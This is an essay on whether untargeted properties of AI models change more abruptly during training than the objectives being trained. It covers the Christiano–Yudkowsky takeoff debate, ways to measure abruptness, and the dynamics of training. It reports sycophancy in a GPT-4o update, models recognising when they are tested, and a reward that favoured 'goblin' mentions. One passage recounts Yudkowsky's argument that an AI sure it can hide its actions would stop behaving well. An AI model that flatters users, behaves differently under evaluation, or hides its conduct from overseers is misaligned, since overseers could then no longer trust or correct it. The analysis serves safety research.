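# Do untargeted model properties change more abruptly than the properties training optimizes?

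## What counts as a training target and what counts as an abrupt change

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that some measured quantity rises or falls. For a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that quantity is first a prediction error and later a reward. Training also changes many properties that no score measures, such as how much the model flatters its users or how readily it recognises a test. AI safety researchers have long asked whether the two kinds of change happen at different speeds. Paul Christiano proposed that they do, based on an analogy with evolution. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing" and can change extremely fast on others. If the same is true of AI, a developer who watches only the training curve may get no warning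 of the changes that matter most for safety.

A target is a quantity that training directly pushes up or down. A side property changes during training although nothing in the objective scores it. Prediction error in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, shows how a target typically behaves. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) measured a small Pythia model's error on a fixed sample of text and found that it fell without reversal from 3.73 at training step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" is a contrasting case. It rose 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and the habit became hard to miss over the next few releases. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no failed evaluation or spike in a training metric had revealed it.

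That contrast is suggestive but proves very little, because the two curves come from different models, and one runs over training steps while the other runs over product releases. OpenAI also later found that its training had been rewarding mentions of goblins after all.

### What each stage of training scores

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. A loss of 3.73 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.4% for the right token, and a loss of 2.68 to about 6.9%. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower this loss. Pretraining optimizes only this loss,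 so truthfulness or self-knowledge can improve it only to the extent that it helps predict text.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, so the score now measures how well it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, which are rated using several reward signals, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals matter as much as which signals are included.

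The training target changes from stage to stage. A model that continues a rude forum post with another rude post does well in pretraining and badly in reinforcement learning. Whether rudeness counts as a target or a side property therefore depends on the stage.

### Being a target is a matter of degree

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, distinguishes abilities that models are directly trained for from other abilities. This is a natural starting point, but most interesting cases fall along a scale, which four grades cover reasonably well.

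At the top stands the objective itself: next-token loss in pretraining, total reward in reinforcement learning.

The next level down consists of components, the small parts that the objective adds up. Dahiya and Blondin studied one called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Pretraining does score this, since ordinary text contains such sentences, but they make up so little of the average that performance on them can change a lot without visibly affecting the loss. In the small Pythia model, the loss kept falling while the share of prompts on which the right name outscored the repeated one sank to 31.7%, well below the 50% expected by chance. That share later rose to nearly 100%. It is only an indirect measure of what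 the loss rewards, which is the probability of the right name. Even at the low point, that probability averaged 1.2%, hundreds of times what an untrained model would give it. A component can also be large enough to show in the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how models learned to continue a repeated sequence within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and how a small bump appeared in the loss at the same time.

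The next category is correlates, properties that the objective doesn't score but that tend to accompany something it does. The standard example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the new changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after its release. Two parts of the reward had opposite effects on sycophancy, though neither scored it directly, and a shift in their balance was enough to increase it.

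At the bottom are free properties, which the training objective does not affect as far as anyone can tell. The best candidate is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. No known reward encourages it, and developers would prefer less of it, but its classification as free is provisional. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), whose results are summarised in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training and counted how often it said it was being tested. The rate was negligible through pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell with training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. A property unaffected by training would be unlikely to change with the stages in this way, so something in them is probably affecting it, though nobody has identified what.

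A property's classification can change once someone audits the rewards, as it did with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit was therefore a correlate of what training rewarded, at least under the Nerdy setting, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. The reward did not apply outside that setting, yet mentions rose there by nearly the same proportion during training.

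If Christiano's idea is right, properties should change more abruptly the lower they are on this scale, from the objective through components and correlates to free properties, and this can be tested.

### A measure of abruptness

Testing whether a property changes abruptly requires a numerical measure of abruptness. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the field's best-known definition, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, but this definition doesn't provide such a measure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses an older score called "breakthroughness", which divides the overall gain by the typical change in performance between neighbouring model sizes. The score is large when performance stays flat across most sizes and then jumps, but it has no upper limit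 and depends on how many model sizes were trained.

A share is easier to carry from one setting to another. Choose a fraction f of the range under study, say a tenth. Slide a window of that width along the horizontal axis and find the place where the property changes most. Then:

abruptness = (largest change inside any such window) / (highest value − lowest value)

A property that moves at a constant pace scores f, here 0.1. One that moves all at once scores 1.

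*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks subject–verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is") in ten training runs of a mid-sized Pythia model. The median margin in favour of the correct verb was 3.35 at step 2,000 and 3.39 at the end of training. An untrained model favours neither form, so the margin starts near zero. The change therefore looks extremely abrupt, with about 99% of it falling within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, or 1.4% of the run.

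But the loss does not look much smoother by the same measure. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over some 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia model had reached 3.73 by step 1,000. About 87% of the drop in loss over the first 10,000 steps came in the first 1,000, and the decline looks "steady" because the plot begins after that steep part.

Both changes look much less abrupt on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up equal space. The first 1,000 steps take up three quarters of the axis to step 10,000, so 87% of the fall is spread over 75% of the range. The agreement margin makes 99% of its gain over the first 64%. These figures are coarse and come from two different model sizes, and finer checkpoints might still reveal a jump inside either stretch. But "learned within 2% of training" is not evidence of a difference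 between targets and side properties without the same figure for the target, computed over the same range and on the same axis.

### Steps, scale and release dates

Studies of abruptness use three horizontal axes, and people slide between them rather freely.

Training steps follow one model as it learns. Here the choice of unit matters less than it might seem. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) replotted a sudden gain in grammar against the size of the model's weights, their distance from the starting point, and the length of the path they had travelled. The gain was still abrupt on all three measures.

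The second axis, scale, compares finished models of different sizes and has no single unit. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of training computation. The two models are therefore far apart when scale is measured in parameters and close together when it is measured in computation.

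Plotting a property against release date, the third option, compares products that each combine many changes. OpenAI describes testing minor adjustments independently and then combining them into one updated model. Each of the changes behind the sycophantic GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own. A curve over calendar time can also bend without any training. Goblin mentions in one version of ChatGPT dropped in March 2026 because OpenAI had retired the Nerdy setting.

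A jump on one axis, such as training steps, need not appear on another, such as model size. Suppose that every model in a family learns to multiply suddenly, the large ones at step 10,000 and the small ones at step 50,000, and that all of them train for 100,000 steps. Each run contains a jump, but the finished models can all multiply, so a plot of this ability against model size is flat. If every run stopped at step 30,000 instead, only the large models could multiply, and the plot would show a jump simply because training ended earlier. The example is close to reality, since *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that larger models generally learned hard arithmetic tasks in fewer steps.

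Plotting a side property against the target itself is a partial remedy, since it compares the two more directly. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plotted task accuracy against prediction error on unseen text and found that models of different sizes followed roughly the same curve. Accuracy on some tasks still improved gradually, while on others it rose quickly once the error fell below a certain level.

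### Three ways to get a false jump

A long sampling interval, the gap between two successive measurements, can make a gradual change look abrupt, because the data don't show how the property changed within the interval. For example, some misbehaviour might rise steadily from 2% of conversations on 1 February to 38% on 1 May, or 12 points a month. If the developer releases models only on 1 January and 1 July, outsiders see 2% and then 38%. Monthly measurements over the same period would have given 2, 2, 14, 26, 38, 38 and 38%. When releases are six months apart, a three-month rise that starts at a random time has an even chance of falling entirely between two releases and looking like a single jump.

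Widely spaced checkpoints can hide how abruptly a property changes during a training run. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, Dahiya and Blondin saw one component that later suppresses the wrong name go from under 1% of its attention on that name to 85%. We can't tell from those checkpoints whether the change took fifty steps or the full thousand. The gaps are even wider when comparing models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues report a jump for Google's PaLM on a word-meaning test between two models that differ tenfold in training computation.

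The second source of false jumps is the metric, the rule that turns behaviour into a number. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition*, the logarithm of the right answer's probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%, when accuracy was still between zero and 15%. Researchers have long disputed which of the two metrics deserves more trust, but the choice affects any comparison of training targets with side properties. Loss is a logarithm of probability, while misconduct is usually measured by counting incidents, so anyone who plots one against the other builds a difference in smoothness into the comparison before looking at any model.

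Metrics also change between reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a "substantial increase" in the same behaviour, to about 6%. Plotted together, the two figures would show a fall of about half instead of an increase. The scenarios or the threshold for counting probably differed, so the figures can't be used to measure the pace of change.

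Third, averaging can hide abrupt changes. The loss combines billions of predictions of every kind, so many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained models on families of puzzles and measured accuracy on each family at 20 points during training. In one model, 164 families improved, 11 stayed at zero and one got worse. Individual families went abruptly from failure to high accuracy, but the aggregate curve did not show these jumps. The model was being trained on these puzzles, so the jumps cannot be explained by the puzzles being untargeted.

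### What a fair test must hold fixed

A fair test therefore measures the targeted and untargeted properties in the same training runs, at the same checkpoints, over the same range of the same axis, and with the same type of metric. The two properties should also be similarly broad. For example, a test could compare one narrow skill that the objective scores with one narrow habit that it doesn't, or compare broad averages of each kind.

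Identifying an abrupt change also takes several runs. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of each model size on addition, varying only random factors such as the starting point, and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained only one model per size would have reported a jump. In another experiment, with 80 copies of a larger model, the distribution of general prediction loss had a single smooth peak, while loss on a multiple-choice exam fell into clusters. Exam questions were part of the training mix, so the clustered loss was a component of the objective and its clustering doesn't support Christiano's claim about untargeted properties.

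Researchers also have to control for selection by choosing their list of properties before they look at the curves. A training run has one objective and thousands of side properties, and people write up the side properties that surprised them. If even one in a hundred jumps by chance, the literature will contain many reports of jumps.

The cleanest design would add a single property to the objective in half of the runs, leave it unscored in the rest, and compare how abruptly it changes in each half. This would isolate the effect of being a target because the property itself stays the same. Released models don't allow this comparison. Anthropic evaluates snapshots from various points in training and looks at the trends between them, but outsiders mostly see only the final model, and they don't see everything the reward contained. Even OpenAI needed an audit to find that goblins were among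 the things its own training rewarded.

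## The argument from human evolution that started the debate

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Their brains are similar in design, though the human brain has about three times as many neurons. Yet humans can do far more, such as run nuclear power stations. Some AI researchers expect the same pattern in AI, where a system only somewhat larger or better designed than its predecessor could be vastly more capable. Researchers call such a leap a fast takeoff.

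Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has long defended this view. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated it in writing in September 2021, he put the human case in two figures: chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but not 10% of the human impact on their surroundings. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a more careful version, in which evolution produced a jump in what intelligence achieves, though not necessarily in intelligence itself. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.)

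Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had answered the argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, where he made his claim about untargeted properties.

### Christiano's reply

In his reply, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he starts by arguing that the abilities that make humans so powerful, such as designing technology, doing science and accumulating culture, did little to help chimpanzees survive and reproduce. They must have helped somewhat, or humans would never have evolved. But they helped so little that some simple change might have made a chimpanzee far better at these things without selection ever favouring that change.

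Selection pressures can also change quickly. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that made little difference to survival may begin to matter a great deal. Selection then favours simple improvements that it didn't favour before, and the skill improves rapidly.

AI developers, on the other hand, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a model much better at science, they have a strong incentive to make it as soon as they find it, so easy improvements don't accumulate unused. Christiano therefore thought progress in usefulness was "much more likely to be linear". He added that rapid changes happen all the time in features of human technology that nobody is optimizing.

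He granted that something like a sudden shift in what matters often happens while an individual model trains, but not across the community of AI researchers. So his claim is mainly about how the best available systems change from one year to the next.

Christiano also put a limit on how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose that H is the hypothesis that intelligence leaps by its nature, and S is his story about selection. If S would have been enough to produce the human leap, then seeing the leap can multiply the odds of H by no more than:

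P(leap | H) / P(leap | not H) ≤ 1 / P(S | not H)

Someone who would have given his story a 25% chance before looking at the human record can multiply the odds of H by at most four, which raises a 10% belief in H to about 31%. For someone who gave the story only 5%, the limit is a factor of 20, and a 10% belief could rise to 69%. Yudkowsky objected on this point, writing that theories that excuse away the few contradictory data points often don't deserve a high prior probability. The formula is sound, but how much reassurance it offers depends on the story's prior probability, which nobody knows how to estimate.

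### What would change AI Impacts' mind

AI Impacts makes a similar counterargument but focuses more on what selection rewarded, which it describes as the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It finds it unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids (humans and their close relatives). If they are not, breeding for human-like success should at some point produce animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that are humanlike but somewhat worse. The gap between apes and humans would then result from what selection favoured, and a developer who aimed at human-like abilities would pass through the stages that evolution skipped.

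AI Impacts also considers a version of the argument based on brain size. If a brain three times larger is so much more capable, more computing hardware might bring similar gains. But developers who knew that hardware brought such large gains would already be using enormous amounts of it, so it would be odd if no one had made these gains before AI reached human level.

The group names three questions whose answers could make the evolutionary argument compelling. The first is whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular cognitive abilities, and whether evolution was plausibly optimizing for those abilities, perhaps indirectly. The second is how much of human success comes from individual minds and how much from sharing innovations across a population. The third is how brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence or to particular skills. The first question matters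 most for Christiano's rule. If humans were radically better at something that selection had already favoured in apes, a targeted property would have changed abruptly, and his reply would fail in the case he devised it for.

### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* because he thought the argument from human evolution had received too little scrutiny for how influential it was. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs.

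As Ngo set it up, Christiano's reply works only if the answer to both questions is yes. A commenter multiplied Ngo's credences, 0.5 and 0.3, to get 0.15, which leaves an 85% chance that the reply fails if the answers are independent. Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that this was an argument about an argument about an argument, and that at each level he lost confidence that the debate was still about the right thing. Another commenter thought that a yes to the chimpanzee question supported fast takeoff, since simple changes to AI might then have large effects too. Because readers disagreed about which answer supports which side, the credences are best taken as a record of Ngo's uncertainty.

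Ngo's reasons are more useful than his numbers. To judge whether simple changes would have been enough, he asked why other animals have so little culture. He gave a 45% probability to the explanation that fits Christiano's argument, which is that selection doesn't directly favour cultural skills in less intelligent animals. For example, language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. He had doubts about this explanation, because altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. Still, he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

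He put a 40% probability on culture not being very useful until an animal's other abilities are well developed. In his example, each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the chain of transmission ends at the first failure. The expected length of the chain, counting the person who started it, is 1 / (1 − p). At 90% accuracy a skill passes through 10 people on average, at 95% through 20, and at 99% through 100. The same small gain in accuracy therefore lengthens the chain more when copying is already accurate. If culture works like this, its usefulness rises steeply even when the abilities behind it improve steadily. Selecting for culture from the beginning would then have brought little benefit for a long time, followed by a great deal.

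A commenter pointed out that the formula describes one skill at a time. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so steadily improving accuracy might make skills teachable one after another. The total stock of culture could then grow gradually, which is another case of many small jumps averaging into a smooth curve. Ngo agreed that his example was not conclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others.

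The remaining 15% went to the idea that advanced culture is too complex to evolve without strong general intelligence. This would also be a reason to expect sudden gains in AI, since a system might acquire a difficult skill quickly once it had everything the skill depends on.

### Whether developers select for what they want

Ngo's doubts about developers come partly from history. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early versions of them, but neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Ngo suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. He also worries that growing computing power could magnify such oversights, because an idea that researchers find ten years late may produce a much bigger jump than it would have on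 older machines.

He also doubts that developers can train for what they want even when they know what it is, a problem he calls "capabilities misspecification". OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text and hoped that this would produce broader skills. Developers in such a case want usefulness but don't train for it directly, so it could improve abruptly for the same reason that culture did. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier critique of Christiano, raises the related problem that researchers have mostly optimized narrow stand-ins for intelligence and may not get a true measure of it until they have much better theories of it.

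This is a serious problem for a simple version of Christiano's rule, since what developers want differs from what training scores. Rewards for correctness and helpfulness, like those OpenAI now uses in post-training, bring the two closer. Developers also discard designs that prove useless, which selects for usefulness even when the loss function doesn't. Ngo himself gives another reason to expect smooth progress in economic value. People can cover for whatever an AI does badly, so a system with uneven abilities still earns money, whereas a wild animal has to be reasonably good at everything it needs to survive.

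### The physics student

In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader defended Christiano with an analogy to a physics student. After years of studying physics, which requires a good deal of mathematics, the student wants to do research on general relativity. He takes up abstract algebra to understand the mathematics better, and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph would show a sudden leap in his ability in algebra but not in physics. If he had studied algebra first, there would have been no such leap. The reader argued that the student hadn't learned algebra earlier because he wasn't trying to, not because he was bad at learning it, and that selection likewise was not favouring culture.

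Ngo answered that culture is eventually very useful for survival, so one could equally say that evolution was optimizing for fitness but doing it badly. The reader replied that this was not wrong but didn't help predict anything, and asked whether a monkey born with a little culture would have more children as a result. Before the physics story came up, Ngo had proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, choosing the most promising ones in each generation. The reader expected much smoother progress than in human history, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run this experiment, but its design suits the question because it compares the same trait with and without selection for it.

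The story supports a slightly different claim from the one it is meant to defend. The student's algebra improves abruptly when he opens an algebra textbook and starts trying to learn algebra, because years of studying something else have given him the prerequisites. Christiano's description of selection starting to "care" about a skill has the same structure. In both cases, the abrupt change comes just after the property becomes a target, not while it is untargeted. AI training also switches targets, for example when reinforcement learning takes over from text prediction. The analogy gives a reason to look for abrupt changes soon after these switches, in the properties that the new stage rewards.

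### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky accepted part of Christiano's reply. Neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be general problem solvers, so he agreed that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. But he argued that this progress need not be smooth. Natural selection got from an ape to a human without adding many genes, and brains it had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear reactors. Some small design changes therefore produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever selection was rewarding at the time, and AI developers could come across such a change too.

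Christiano answered that if generality is so valuable, developers will give up speed and low cost to get it early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky found this very plausible for the first general systems, but he denied that it implied anything about how long the weak stage would last, since somebody might then use a hundred times as much computing power on the same design.

His favourite comparison was with a nuclear chain reaction. If each round of fission produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 rounds about one neutron in 22,000 is left. Raising the factor by 0.2%, to 1.001, gives about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start after the same number of rounds. The output would jump even if the engineers were optimizing only for output. If intelligence has a threshold like this, it would also jump when training targets it, so Christiano's distinction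 between targeted and untargeted properties would offer no protection against abrupt change.

Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean has a reason to behave well, since its operators would catch it misbehaving. An AI that is certain it can hide everything no longer has that reason, so its conduct could change completely after only a small improvement in its ability to conceal things. Christiano can accept this example and keep his position, since developers don't want concealment.

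The two disagreed more sharply about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky held that it broke the trend in playing strength although it contained little new technology. Playing strength was certainly its target. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been driving progress, and that even this one took a few years. His explanation therefore depends on the amount of effort as well as its direction, and the history of technology is a better test of it than one board game.

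Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for a bet and didn't find one. Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions concern a moment shortly before the end of the world, so a bet on them would be hard to collect. Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look unusual as AI reached what Yudkowsky calls the core of generality. Yudkowsky answered that his view allowed for a technology that made no big jump on existing tasks but improved much faster on others that few people were working on. This is surprisingly close to Christiano's own position, which is that progress will be smooth on what everyone measures but may leap elsewhere. Christiano favored a gradual takeoff but still put the chance of a fast one at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022).

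### Pope's alternative explanation

Quintin Pope, another writer on AI alignment, thinks that culture caused the human leap and that a change of target had nothing to do with it. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die, and only genes carry improvements forward. Culture let humans keep some of what they learned, Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with.)

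Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. In his account, individual brains had been improving smoothly, but the share of their learning that they passed on to the next generation rose suddenly.

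Pope sees no comparable bottleneck in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps, throwing the result away and making one small change to the design. Each leading model also uses several times as much computing power as its predecessor, so even perfect reuse of the earlier work would not add much. Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, through AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he thinks the evidence for it has to come from AI.

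One critic replied that passing on learned information is so useful that other species must have evolved it too. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, and up to a tenth of the neurons in some regions of a monkey's brain respond both when it acts and when it sees another do the same. If animals could already pass on what they learned, something else must have set off the human leap, and it might have an equivalent in AI. Pope answered that this kind of learning gives each generation a fixed head start, while human culture lets knowledge keep accumulating. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why knowledge began to accumulate in only one species. In a later review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) also finds human evolution a poor analogy for AGI.

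Pope and Christiano both warn AI researchers against drawing strong conclusions from the human leap, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. If Pope is right, culture took off because a bottleneck opened, and would have taken off whether or not selection favoured it. The human case would then no longer be an example of an untargeted property changing abruptly, so it would not support Christiano's rule, which it inspired.

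### How much one leap can show

None of these explanations predicted the leap. Christiano's account requires a moment when selection began to favour culture strongly, but nobody in the debate dates that moment independently of the leap. Had culture developed slowly over 50 million years, the same account could have explained this by supposing that selection came to favour culture slowly.

The case also comes from a single lineage. Ngo looked for other leaps that might have been possible long before they evolved, and suggested the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record. Fossils don't record fitness over time, so we can't tell from them whether fitness changed smoothly during either event. Biologists can measure fitness over time in bacteria that evolve in the laboratory.

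People can also disagree about what evolution was optimizing for. Christiano considered the objection that evolution always optimizes for fitness, so humans taking over the world looks like an abrupt change in the target itself. He answered that selection can't look ahead, and that it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. This is sensible biology, but it lets the analyst decide afterwards whether culture was part of the target. The claim that untargeted properties change more abruptly can't be proved wrong if any property that changes abruptly is counted as untargeted. AI offers a better test, because developers write down the training objective before they see what it produces.

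One defender of Christiano suggested that intelligence may have grown continuously once evolution began selecting for it, and that the growth looks sudden only on a graph that covers all of evolution. A few million years is brief in the history of life, but it is more than 100,000 human generations.

For AI, Christiano's argument predicts that capabilities developers want and can measure will improve smoothly from one leading system to the next, while properties nobody is seeking may change abruptly. The word "may" makes this hard to refute, because gradual change in an unsought property is no evidence against it. Refuting it would require showing that wanted capabilities jump about as often and as far as unsought properties do. We would expect that pattern if Yudkowsky is right about thresholds, because crossing a threshold has the same effect whether or not anyone is seeking the result.

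## Why an optimized quantity might change more smoothly, in theory

Christiano's argument is about what evolution and developers select for over many generations or many models. Within a single training run, we can compare the optimized quantity with other properties more precisely, because we know the rule training uses to change the model.

### Two rate equations

Call the full list of a model's parameters θ, its loss L, and some side property S, which could be a score for flattery. The gradient of L, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which L would rise if that parameter alone increased. ∇S is the same list for S. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to ∇L. If the steps are infinitely small, the parameters change at the rate dθ/dt = −∇L, where t is training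 time. It follows that:

dL/dt = −|∇L|²

dS/dt = −∇S·∇L = −|∇S| |∇L| cos φ

Here |∇L| is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and φ is the angle between the two gradients.

The right-hand side of the first equation is never positive, so the loss L can't rise. In the second equation, S falls when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, rises when they point in broadly opposite directions, and stops changing when they are at right angles. Being the training target therefore matters in one respect, because the angle can change during training and cause S to reverse direction, which L can't do. Biologists use a similar equation for traits that selection changes only indirectly.

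Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 1. Its loss is L = x²/2 + 50y², and S = x − y is a property that training doesn't target. Gradient descent shrinks y a hundred times faster than x, so S rises from 0 to 0.94 by time 0.05, then falls back towards zero over the next few units of time. The loss can't rise under these equations, but it can still fall steeply. It drops from 50.5 to 0.45 by time 0.05, which is 99% of its total fall.

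Nearly all of the later decline in S happens during the last 1% of L's fall. This is possible because L falls at a rate equal to |∇L|², while S changes at a rate proportional to |∇L|. If |∇L| is 0.01, |∇S| is 1 and the two gradients are aligned, the loss falls by 0.0001 per unit of time while S changes by 0.01, a hundred times as much. A developer watching a nearly flat loss curve could therefore miss a large change in S.

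There is a limit to how fast this can happen. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves a bound on how far a model's outputs on new inputs can move during a stretch of training. For a single side property whose gradient is never longer than G, over a stretch of length T, the same reasoning gives:

(change in S)² ≤ G² × T × (fall in L)

If G = 1 and the loss falls by 0.01, S can change by up to 1 over 100 units of time, but by at most 0.1 in one unit. A side property can therefore change a lot over a long plateau, but it can't change abruptly while the loss barely changes unless it is extremely sensitive to the parameters.

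A tiny change in a model's parameters can tip it from one yes-or-no answer to the other. Amir constructs a simple classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones, and whose accuracy on unseen examples goes from zero to 100% in an arbitrarily short time. The classifier learns one part of its task quickly and another slowly. If it learns them at rates of 1 and 0.05, the entire rise in accuracy takes less than 0.01 units of time, at around time 13.9. During that rise, the average squared error on the same examples falls by less than 0.03% of its starting value, because every example goes from slightly wrong to slightly right at almost the same moment.

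Training optimizes neither accuracy nor squared error here, since both are measured on examples outside the training set. Whether training optimizes a quantity therefore can't explain why accuracy jumps and squared error doesn't. Amir offers the construction as proof that such a jump is possible, but doesn't claim that ordinary networks are organised this way.

Real training also departs from the equations. Its steps have a finite size, and each one uses a small random batch of data, so the measured loss fluctuates and sometimes rises. Even in the idealized case, only the training loss is certain not to rise. The error on unseen examples behaves like S and can rise while the training loss falls.

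### Many small jumps in one average

The loss of large language models falls smoothly in practice, and the usual explanation is that averaging hides many small jumps. The rate equations don't explain this smoothness.

Suppose a model's score is the average of 1,000 equally weighted skills, each either absent (0%) or present (100%). When one skill appears, the average rises by 0.1 percentage points. If the skills appear at evenly spaced times, any tenth of the training run contains 100 of them. The average then has an abruptness of 0.1, the value for a constant pace, while each skill has an abruptness of 1. This smoothness depends on the timing as much as on the number of skills. If 600 of them appeared together, the average would jump by 60 percentage points.

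Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of how loss depends on scale. They propose that prediction breaks down into discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th most common quantum follows a power law:

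p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a positive constant that determines how quickly quanta become rarer. Suppose that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A model with the first n quanta then has an avoidable loss equal to that amount times the combined share of all the quanta it still lacks. Adding up the shares beyond n gives approximately:

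L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

L_n is the loss after the model has learned n quanta, and L_∞ is the loss that would remain if it had learned all of them. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a smooth power law in size. Researchers observe smooth laws of this kind in large models.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles, with α set to 0.4. Loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss declined smoothly. At that setting, the most common puzzle makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. Learning the most common puzzle therefore lowers the overall loss visibly, and only the drops from the many rare puzzles are too small to see in it.

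The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, average loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083 across the six smaller models, but the seventh and largest did not fit the curve. At that exponent, halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. On some individual words, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers explain this by supposing that most words depend on many quanta. They acknowledge that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

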